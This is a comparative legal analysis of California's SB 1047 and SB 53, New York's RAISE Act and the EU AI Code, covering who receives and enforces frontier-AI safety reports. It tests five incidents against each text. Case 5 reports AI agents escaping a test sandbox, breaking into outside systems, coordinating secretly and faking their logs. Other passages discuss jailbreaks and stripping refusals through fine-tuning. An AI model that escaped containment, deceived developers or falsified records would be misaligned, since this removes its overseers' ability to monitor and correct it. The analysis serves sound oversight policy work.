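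Whether a company classifies its refusal training as safety or security mostly doesn't affect which authority examines it, because each law or code sends both subjects to the same authority. The exceptions come from cybersecurity regulators with separate powers, and from differences in what each authority's staff know.

### The authorities in each text

| Text | Who receives the risk plan | Who receives incident reports | Who makes rules or guidance | Who can penalise a developer |
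|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney General: redacted copy, full text on request | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General, through a court |
| SB 53 | Nobody; the developer publishes it | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services, on federal reporting standards only | Attorney General, through a court |
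| First RAISE Act | Attorney General and homeland security division, including the full text | The same two | None named | Attorney General, through a court |
| Amended RAISE Act | Nobody, unless a new state office requires it by rule | The new office, in the Department of Financial Services | The new office | Attorney General, through a court; the new office for registration failures |
| EU Code and AI Act | AI Office: full text | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | European Commission, including the AI Office | European Commission, by its own decision |

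California's SB 1047 would have required developers to send the Attorney General a redacted protocol, a redacted audit report, an annual statement of compliance and every incident report. The Attorney General could also have requested the unredacted protocol and audit report, and sued over what they revealed.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, mainly to approve regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency. The board would not have collected these documents or brought cases. The regulations would have covered computing thresholds and audits. The guidance would have covered ways to prevent unreasonable risks, including "more specific components" of developers' duties, and developers would have had to consider it. The board could therefore have influenced misuse safeguards. For example, if the guidance had recommended output filters for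 models that are good at chemistry, a developer that didn't use them would have found it harder to show reasonable care.

SB 53 has different offices receive documents and enforce the law. In AGORA's copy of the law, the Office of Emergency Services runs the channel for incident reports and receives large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Those agencies presumably include the Attorney General's office, but the law doesn't require the emergency office to forward anything. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. Employees can report dangers directly to the Attorney General, so that office has one source of information that doesn't depend on a referral. The Department of Technology only recommends changes to the law's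 definitions.

California's emergency office cannot write new safety rules, but it can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard might then stop reporting incidents to the state. New York's version of this clause requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report.

Under the first RAISE Act, the authorities that received documents included the enforcer, the Attorney General. Developers had to make their unredacted protocol available to the Attorney General and to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Incident reports went to the same two bodies (DLA Piper, 2025).

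New York's amended act replaces the homeland security division with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Under the State Senate's text, this office "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". That makes a referral more likely than in California but does not guarantee one.

Large developers must also register with the office, renew the registration at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Without a current registration, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence in that respect, but the act has no provision for refusing a registration because a model's safeguards are weak. The act itself lists only the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts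 as details to register, though the office can require more information.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), written before the amendment, described the Attorney General's power to enforce the RAISE Act as exclusive, which is still nearly true. The new office can penalise a developer that fails to register, gives false details or does not pay its share, but only the Attorney General can act when a developer breaks its framework or makes a misleading claim about refusals.

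The EU gives more power to a single authority. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines itself, which the provider can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act allows any authority to take a model off the market.

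### Who can read the unredacted plan

A developer that redacts its framework under SB 53 must keep the removed text for five years, but the law does not name anyone who may ask to see it. The rule still helps investigators because California's Attorney General has general powers to subpoena company records and has already used them against OpenAI. But investigators usually issue a subpoena after they suspect a violation, and the redacted version may give them no reason to suspect one.

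New York copied the five-year rule but left itself a way to get the full text of developers' frameworks. Section 1429 of the amended act says the new office may consider requiring "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office." The act allows redactions when a developer "publishes" a document, so a framework sent privately to the office would arguably have to be complete. A developer that refused to send it might face a penalty, because the Attorney General can sue over a failure to transmit a required document.

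Companies would have some reason to worry about such a rule. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from New York's freedom of information law, but it does not exempt frameworks, so a company would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. SB 1047 addressed this problem by exempting any protocol that a developer disclosed to the Attorney General.

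Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of approving it. In the European Commission's copy of the Code, a company can redact its model report only where national security laws require it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Its staff could therefore read some of a model's answers to chemistry questions instead of relying on the company's description of them.

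The European public may see less of these documents than the American public. Signatories to the EU code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require every large developer to publish its framework. Compared with the two states, the EU relies more on a well-informed regulator and less on outside readers.

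### What redactions can hide

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. SB 1047's grounds for redaction included public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, but not cybersecurity.

A company gains little by calling its misuse safeguards cybersecurity. Doing so would let it withhold the details of an output filter on the cybersecurity ground, but the public safety ground already covers anything that would help a criminal get past the filter. This includes the phrases that trigger the filter and the number of suspicious questions a customer can ask before a member of staff reviews the account.

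Test results are harder to judge. Suppose a company finds that one style of prompt gets past its model's refusals in 40% of attempts. Publishing the style would help people who want to make weapons. Publishing only the percentage would help them much less, and researchers and business customers would learn that the safeguard is weak. A cautious company might redact both, citing public safety.

Under either state's law, the company would have to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the explanation could also be vague. Outsiders would know that something about testing was missing, but not whether it was instructions for a jailbreak or an embarrassing test result.

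Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have checked a company's redactions by asking for the full protocol. In the EU, a company can remove details from its published summary to keep its mitigations effective or to protect commercial information, but the AI Office still has the full version. SB 53 has no routine check of this kind, so a company could redact too much for years before anyone with legal powers noticed.

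### Whether placement decides the regulator

None of the five texts splits safety and security documents between different authorities. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would receive reports of a mass poisoning and of a theft of model weights that caused a death through the same channel. In the EU, the AI Office receives information about refusal training and encryption in the same model report. If the nerve-agent customer succeeded and a case followed under any of the texts, the enforcer would be the same whether refusals were classed as safety or security measures.

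Reports of imminent danger are a partial exception. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to send them to an authority that is appropriate given "the nature of that incident". For a planned poisoning, that would be the police or the FBI, while for an attack on a hospital's computers it might also include a cybersecurity agency. The recipient depends on the expected incident rather than on the chapter in which the developer described its safeguards.

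### Overlap with cybersecurity regulators

New York chose a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, whose role under the RAISE Act overlaps with its own cybersecurity regulation. That regulation requires even insurance agencies to file a yearly form that either certifies compliance or admits non-compliance, according to Big I New York's *NY CYBER REG*. Alston & Bird note that the RAISE Act also gives the department direct authority over large AI developers outside financial services.

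The cybersecurity regulation covers businesses that need authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so registering models under it doesn't bring a developer under the regulation or require it to file the yearly cybersecurity form. A developer with a licensed payments business would have to file for that business, but the form would concern the business's own systems. Refusal training would not come under the regulation just because a developer called it "security".

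The department could still learn about misuse through its older role overseeing banks and insurers. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the department has told these companies that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments. Suppose a hacker uses a chatbot to write malware and breaks into a New York bank. The bank may have to report the attack to the department, but the chatbot's developer probably would not, because the amended RAISE Act covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. One part of the department might then know of misuse that the AI office had not heard about, and the act has no rule on sharing information between them.

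The EU has a similar overlap. Its main network security law, the NIS2 Directive, requires companies in important sectors, including cloud computing, to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to national authorities. Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses, so if model weights were stolen from their servers, they could have to report the theft to both a national authority and the AI Office. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that rents servers from others and sells only access to a model.

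A jailbreak would rarely count as a significant incident under NIS2. The customer uses the service in the ordinary way, the network keeps running and nobody's data leaks. Describing refusals as a security mitigation in a company's documents would not change this, because the directive has its own definition of an incident.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and helps national authorities work together, but it does not supervise or fine AI developers. The AI Office could usefully consult it about encryption and access controls, but would have less reason to ask it whether a model's answers would help a chemist.

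### What each authority knows about misuse

An authority's expertise probably affects misuse safeguards more than its formal powers do. A compliance specialist can check whether a company encrypts its weights or requires two-factor logins. To judge whether a model's refusals would stop the customer who wants to make a nerve agent, an authority needs someone who is good at jailbreaking models and someone who can tell a working recipe from a useless one.

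SB 1047 came closest to requiring that mix of expertise. Its Board of Frontier Models would have had separate seats for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. But the board would have approved rules and guidance, while the Attorney General's staff would have read the protocols.

California's Office of Emergency Services deals with disasters and houses the state's cybersecurity coordination centre, so it is a sensible office to receive reports of an attack. That experience is less useful for assessing safeguards before anything goes wrong, but SB 53 does not give the office that job. New York's homeland security division had similar strengths. The Department of Financial Services is more used to supervising companies over many years, which suits a law based on written plans, but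 it has no obvious background in chemical weapons.

New York is trying to build technical expertise elsewhere. In November 2026, Governor Hochul announced a state research centre that will independently test frontier AI systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Its researchers will examine whether systems "can be manipulated" and whether they can produce dangerous results (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). That could include testing refusals and filters. But the amended RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models, so the centre may have to rely on their cooperation or on the versions that any customer can buy.

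Sharing reports could also help, since the same developers will report to several governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act would allow this, because the office can send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's list of recipients is narrower, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so New York could probably send reports to California more easily than it could receive them.

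### Implementation in late 2026

New York's office, known as DIGIT, was still very small in the autumn. Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. Hochul also suggested the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The office's registration portal opened on 10 November.

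The Attorney General's new enforcement unit was at an equally early stage. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that hiring was under way and that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, would lead the unit. It will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. When New York begins enforcement in January, the team that brings cases will be new, as will the separate team that receives the reports.

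California's reporting channel is further along because SB 53 took effect a year before New York's amended act will. It is hard to tell how much the channel has revealed, since the emergency office's first annual report on critical safety incidents and the Attorney General's first report on employees' disclosures are not due until 2027. The emergency office must also anonymise and aggregate its report. Because so few companies train frontier models, even an anonymous summary could identify one of them, and the office may have to leave out the details most useful for comparing safeguards.

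In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, using the mildest of its new enforcement powers. These requests are more useful when the AI Office already has the company's plan, because it can compare a signatory's answers with the framework and model report that the signatory submitted. Meta declined to sign the Code, so the AI Office may have to start by asking what safeguards Meta has.

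### Federal action

SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not set its own standard for refusing requests for help with chemical weapons. Federal law can override SB 53 in turn, but Congress has not passed a law that does so.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and told the Department of Justice to challenge conflicting state laws through an AI Litigation Task Force. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid. Soon after Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had begun any enforcement action.

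The order has not stopped either state from building its system, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it. The disagreement continues. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The dispute affects California's lawsuit against OpenAI less than it would affect a case under SB 53, because the lawsuit relies on general laws about business conduct and public nuisance.

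Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals by members of Congress, none of them yet law, that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would provide for evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. A developer could therefore have to satisfy the Commerce Department as well as California and New York.

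Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change misuse safeguards the most, because it would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. The regulator might have to decide whether a model's refusals and filters were good enough before any customer could test them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability fits the Hugging Face hack better than the nerve-agent case, in which the model did what its user asked.

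## Five incidents tested against every text

The five incidents all involve a developer that every text would cover and that has signed the EU Code. This section treats SB 1047 and both versions of the RAISE Act as if they were in force, although SB 1047 never became law, New York has replaced the first RAISE Act, and the amended version has not yet taken effect. In every case, the state Attorney General would enforce the American texts, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, would enforce the AI Act.

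### Case 1: A customer gets expert help towards a biological weapon

A customer with a paid account gets past a model's refusals and gets expert help with making a biological weapon. The police arrest the customer before the weapon is made, and nobody falls ill.

Of the incidents SB 1047 requires developers to report, the closest match is unauthorized use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm". The bill counts a biological weapon as a critical harm only if it results in mass casualties, which did not happen here, so this category applies only if "to cause" refers to the customer's intent. That is the better reading, because a reportable incident only has to increase the risk of a critical harm. The failure of the model's refusals might also count as a "critical failure" of a technical control. The developer would probably have to report the incident to the Attorney General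 within 72 hours.

The first RAISE Act avoids the problem because it covers any unauthorized use that provides evidence of an increased risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report such use to the Attorney General and the homeland security division.

The Attorney General of either state could allege that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, but would need evidence about the refusals as a whole. New York's Attorney General would also have to show that a completed attack would have been a probable consequence of releasing the model.

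Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer probably does not have to report the case, because no harm has occurred. California's emergency office might first hear of it from the police or the news. The Attorney General could sue only over a broken promise or a misleading statement, for example if the developer had promised in its framework to filter questions about pathogens but had switched the filter off.

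The EU Code treats the case as a near miss, which has no reporting deadline but can oblige the developer to reassess its framework and update its model report. In the European Commission's copy, the grounds for both steps include near misses involving a "similar model", one that a signatory assumes to have much the same abilities as its own. If the jailbreak became public, a competitor with a comparable chatbot might therefore have to check whether its own refusals were still good enough.

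### Case 2: A criminal directs an agent through a $1.2 billion cyberattack

A criminal uses an AI agent to break into a payments company and destroy its records, which causes $1.2 billion in damage. The criminal picks the target, reads the agent's progress reports and tells it what to try next.

The damage is above every American threshold, so the result depends on how much the criminal did. SB 1047 is the easiest American text to apply. It covers attacks on critical infrastructure even when a person directs them, and a payments company might count as critical infrastructure if its collapse would badly damage California's economic security. If the company doesn't qualify, another clause covers a model that commits what would be a serious crime with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which arguably describes an agent that works for an hour between instructions.

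Under SB 1047, the developer would probably have to report the attack within 72 hours. If the developer's careless approach to safeguards had made the attack possible, the Attorney General could also seek the bill's largest penalties, because the attack damaged property.

The first RAISE Act counts this $1.2 billion loss as a critical harm only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention". The criminal intervened constantly, so the loss does not qualify. The developer would probably still have to report the attack within 72 hours, because the use was unauthorized and the attack is strong evidence that the same model could do great damage on its own. Proving a breach would be harder, because the Attorney General would have to use a supervised attack as evidence that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk of unsupervised ones.

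SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use similar wording to the first RAISE Act, but they don't list unauthorized use as a reportable incident, so the developer would not have to report the attack. An Attorney General might invoke the separate entry for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", since the agent did things that its developer forbids. But the agent obeyed its user throughout, and the criminal was the one who got around the developer's controls. If the developer's framework promised safeguards against hacking, the Attorney General could allege that the developer broke that promise. The developer could reply that supervised attacks are not a catastrophic risk and so fall outside the framework.

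The answer changes if the criminal gives one instruction and takes no further part. On the better reading, SB 53 covers that attack, and the developer has 15 days to report it to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. Most of the evidence of what the criminal did is in the developer's own logs, so the developer is the first to decide whether the criminal's involvement was "meaningful". Outsiders might never be able to check that decision.

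A signatory of the EU Code would have to report the attack no matter how closely the criminal supervised it. The deadline is five days, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Office could then ask whether the developer's safety mitigations were robust enough, and the Commission could fine the developer for negligently failing to mitigate the risk.

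### Case 3: A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt

Someone breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights of its best model. Months later, there is no sign that the thief has used them.

The EU Code gives the developer five days to report. Its definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of the weights "or associated assets", so an intruder who opened the files without copying them could trigger the duty. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a better model is available for download, but its reporting commitment has no such exemption. A developer might therefore have to report the theft of a model that the Code did not require it to protect.

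SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both list theft of model weights as a reportable incident and give developers 72 hours to report it. Both also require a link between the theft and an increased risk of critical harm, which would be easy to show for a frontier model.

The alleged breach in all three would be inadequate security, but who stole the weights could matter more in the EU. If a foreign intelligence service took them, a signatory could argue that it had not expected such an attacker and that its Security Goal did not cover one. That argument would be weaker in California because SB 1047 expressly requires protections suited to the risk from advanced persistent threats.

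SB 1047 also allows its largest penalties for a violation that causes "theft or misappropriation of property", without specifying whose property. Read literally, this includes the developer's own weights, so the state could heavily fine a company whose violation led to their theft. Such a fine could make sense even though the company is a victim, because the danger from stolen weights falls mostly on other people.

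Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it results in death or bodily injury. The Attorney General could still sue if the developer had broken a promise in its framework about securing the weights, but would have to find out about the theft from someone else. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm.

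There may be an exception if a model deceives its developer in order to copy out its own weights. That could fall under the entry for deceptive techniques, which does not require an injury. The developer might then have to report the incident to California, but not a burglar's theft of the same files.

### Case 4: An outsider removes the refusals from published weights

A developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Somebody outside the company trains a copy to stop refusing requests and posts the result online. Nobody has used it to do harm yet.

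If the developer broke the law here, it probably did so when it published the weights. SB 1047 requires the developer to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from enabling a critical harm, and to account for modifications made after training when it tests the model. The Attorney General could allege that a careful developer would not have relied on refusals that a stranger could remove. Under the first RAISE Act, the allegation would be that publishing the weights created an unreasonable risk.

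Read literally, SB 1047's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If someone removed the refusals for less, the resulting model would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because the bill elsewhere lists the removal of safeguards as a modification that developers must consider. A court might correct it, but the developer could argue for the literal reading.

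SB 1047 probably would not require the developer to report the removal, because it requires reports about derivatives only if the developer controls them. The first RAISE Act has no such limit, and the New York State Senate's text lists the critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". A report would be due within 72 hours if the removal provided evidence of an increased risk. The developer would have to report if it had believed that its refusals would resist tampering and a hobbyist removed them in an afternoon. If it had already known that they were easy to remove, it could say that it had learned nothing new, but would then have to explain why it had published the weights.

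SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require no report. The entry on modified weights applies only to unauthorized modifications that result in death or injury, and many licences for published weights allow people to modify them. The frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, but these weights have been released. The Attorney General would need a specific promise from the developer to enforce, such as a commitment not to publish any model that passed a certain test of biological knowledge.

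The EU Code's security commitment ended when the developer published the weights, but its safety commitment continues. A developer that published the weights with refusals as the only safeguard could have breached the requirement to withstand "fine-tuning attacks". Removing the refusals is not a serious incident, so the developer does not have to report it, but it could be a reason to reassess the framework and update the model report. The developer should notice the removal, because the Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums. The Commission could order a recall, but that would not retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

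### Case 5: Models break into outside systems during tests

The last case is real. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". In a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the company said that it had been testing the models' hacking ability internally and that they had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

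The models were trying to get the answers to the test. They left the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Other developers have since disclosed incidents of their own. Mission Local reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems. It also reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

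#### Whether this is misuse

No user intended harm in these incidents, so they are not misuse in the ordinary sense. The testers had permission to use the models and wanted to find out what the models could do. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the agents "were misusing third parties' resources", but that allegation is about agents misusing other people's computers, whereas SB 1047's cybersecurity clause concerns misuse *of the model*.

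The OpenAI incident still involved misuse safeguards. Arnold and Llerena report that the researchers had turned off the classifiers that released products use to block dangerous hacking requests. These classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs, so they might have blocked part of the attack even without a malicious customer. The main failures, however, were in containing and monitoring the models.

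#### Whether SB 53 required a report

California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

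There is no public sign that any of the three companies filed a report. A voluntary report could exist without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

Arnold and Llerena reached a more cautious conclusion than the emergency office. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, which did not occur. The fourth concerns deception, and they thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI in a way the test was not designed to provoke. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and the link to mass injury or a billion-dollar loss was remote.

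They wrote in July, when it was not publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a clear example of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so the argument for reporting became stronger after the state had announced its conclusion. Whether catastrophic risk increased is still open to doubt, but a developer would struggle to explain why a secret attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company showed no increase in the risk of a worse attack.

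The entry for deception could cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents only if those models had also deceived their developers.

The amended RAISE Act has the same four entries, so the same questions would arise in New York. In both states, the Attorney General could allege that a company had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk, or had broken a promise about internal use that it made in its framework. California's Attorney General has instead sued OpenAI under laws on business conduct and public nuisance.

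#### The same tests under the older texts and the EU Code

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The most direct pathway covers a model autonomously doing something "other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's testers asked the models to complete a test, and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. A developer would have a stronger argument against coverage if its testers had asked for a break-in and the models had broken into the wrong system.

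OpenAI could argue under SB 1047 that the hack only revealed abilities the models already had, and so did not increase the risk. The first RAISE Act requires only evidence of an increased risk, so it covers the hack more clearly.

The 72 hours could have started before Hugging Face contacted OpenAI. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The 72 hours would have started once staff saw enough evidence to support a reasonable belief in an incident, even if they ignored it, but probably not if nobody looked at the evidence.

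The two older texts treat the alleged breach differently because of the word "reasonable". SB 1047's release duties do not apply to "reasonable evaluation" of a model, whereas the first RAISE Act excludes any evaluation from its definition of deployment. California could therefore have argued that a hacking test in a badly secured environment was unreasonable, and that the developer needed adequate safeguards before running it. In New York, even a reckless test would not have counted as deployment. The developer would still have had to report the hack, but the Attorney General would have had fewer grounds to sue.

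Signatories to the EU Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of their model's involvement. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release, although OpenAI could argue that the AI Act does not yet cover a model it has never offered in the EU. The AI Office could ask whether the company should have run the test, because signatories commit to continuing development only while they judge the risks acceptable. The hack happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

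An EU report would also have covered matters that the public investigation left out. The Code requires the report to include a root-cause analysis that covers failed mitigations, and to describe the company's response. METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They were also limited to an 18-day period that began on 26 June.

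### Where the results differ

The table shows whether the developer would have to report each incident. The last column quotes the wording that most distinguishes the texts.

| Case | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU Code | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help towards a biological weapon | Probably, in 72 hours | Probably, in 72 hours | Probably not | No, but documents may need updating | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" (SB 53) |
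| 2. Directed cyberattack | Probably, in 72 hours | Probably, in 72 hours | No | Yes, in 2 or 5 days | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (SB 53) |
| 3. Stolen weights | Yes, in 72 hours | Yes, in 72 hours | No | Yes, in 5 days | "results in death or bodily injury" (SB 53) |
| 4. Refusals removed from published weights | Probably not | Only if it is evidence of increased risk | No | No, but documents may need updating | "controlled by the developer" (SB 1047) |
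| 5. Break-ins during tests | Probably for OpenAI, in 72 hours | Probably, in 72 hours | No, according to California | Probably, in 5 days | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" (SB 53) |

The texts come closest to agreeing on Case 4. In the other four cases, the older American texts would probably require a report and the newer ones probably would not. The EU Code matches the older texts except in Case 1, where it requires the developer to reconsider its own documents instead of notifying anyone immediately.

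SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also treat stolen weights more strictly than misuse when people are hurt. If the thief in Case 3 used the stolen model to injure one person, the developer would have to report it. The developer in Case 1 probably would not have to report it if the customer had released the weapon and injured forty people, because the threshold is more than fifty.

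## Arguments for joining and for separating safety and security duties

A law can join safety and security loosely or tightly. The EU Code joins them loosely, since each company writes one plan but must meet separate standards for safety and security mitigations. A tighter law would impose a single duty to keep the risk acceptable and judge the developer on the overall result. Most writers on the subject agree that developers need both kinds of protection, but disagree about how far the law should separate them and where misuse safeguards belong.

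The drafters have said little about why safety and security duties should be joined or separated. Senator Wiener's written statement for the July 2025 hearing on SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, describes a single safety and security protocol but gives no reason for pairing the two words. Researchers and policy institutes have made fuller arguments.

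### The argument for a joint duty

The case for covering both subjects together rests on three premises:

1. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's misuse safeguards stop working.
2. If the public service gives the same dangerous help, securing the weights does little to prevent the harm.
3. A plan that covers only one of these routes therefore cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

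Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues come close to making this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They describe a company with good controls on its public service but weak protection for its training systems and stored weights. An auditor who examined only the public service would be reassured, although a thief could steal the model and run it without those controls. They conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole.

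The first premise is mostly right. The developer's filters and account bans don't constrain someone who has stolen the model, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's refusals within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that closed models are more capable on average than models with published weights, so a thief could get a stronger model than those already available, without any of the safeguards.

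A few safeguards might still work after a thief steals the model. If a developer keeps papers on nerve agents out of the training data, the thief has to teach the model the chemistry, which is harder than teaching it to stop refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that some recent methods help models resist learning harmful behaviour from a small number of examples. A thief with more examples might still succeed.

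The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Even the most advanced secure hardware depends on dozens of components, and compromising one of them may give an attacker access to the weights.

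The second premise holds for a single dangerous answer, because someone who can get that answer by bypassing a chatbot's safeguards doesn't need to break into a server. The Assembly committee's July analysis describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students bypassed the safeguards of various chatbots and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets much more than a customer does. The thief can ask any number of questions without leaving a record, retrain the model for a particular crime and give copies to others. The developer cannot recall the stolen file, although it can fix a jailbreak in its own service the day after finding it. Weight security is therefore still useful when the public service has weak safeguards, especially against criminals who want to use a model for months.

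Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose a regulator would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. If the chance through ordinary customers is already 1 in 1,000, the total exceeds that limit however well the company guards the weights. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but a company that examines only one route will underestimate the total. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on a similar principle from engineering, that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of any single component.

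This shows that somebody has to consider both routes together, but a regulator could do that under two separate duties by reading both plans and adding up the risks.

A law that covers both safety and security also needs to set a required standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticizes SB 53 for not setting one.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, so the reasoning behind the first premise applies from the day of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such models need a different margin of safety because the developer can no longer use most of the controls that run on its own servers. The remaining safeguards can also fail by accident. Fine-tuning a model on common, harmless data sets has sometimes weakened its refusals.

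*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that some models might enable acute misuse if developers published their weights, even with safeguards. It also warns that keeping other models closed could hold back science or concentrate power. It says that testers need to fine-tune the model maliciously to assess the worst case.

A law that required strong weight security for every model would in effect ban developers from publishing model weights. The EU Code avoids this by ending its security commitment once the weights are available for download. The decision to publish is still a reason to assess safety and security together, because a developer that publishes weights gives up weight security and most of its misuse safeguards at once. If separate teams assess these losses, both may miss how much the developer is giving up in total.

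*The Open-Weight Paradox* disputes that publishing model weights is the decisive weakness. It argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that governments should pay more attention to the computing hardware used to train and run models. Doing so might help against large operations that use stolen or published weights. But governments and data-centre owners would have to do this work, because a developer cannot control other people's hardware through its own plan.

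### The argument for separate duties

Those who want separate duties can rely on three premises of their own:

1. Safety and security assume different adversaries, use different tests and have standards of different maturity.
2. A joint duty lets a company's strength in one field hide its weakness in the other.
3. Companies must keep security details secret, while the public needs to scrutinise their safety claims.

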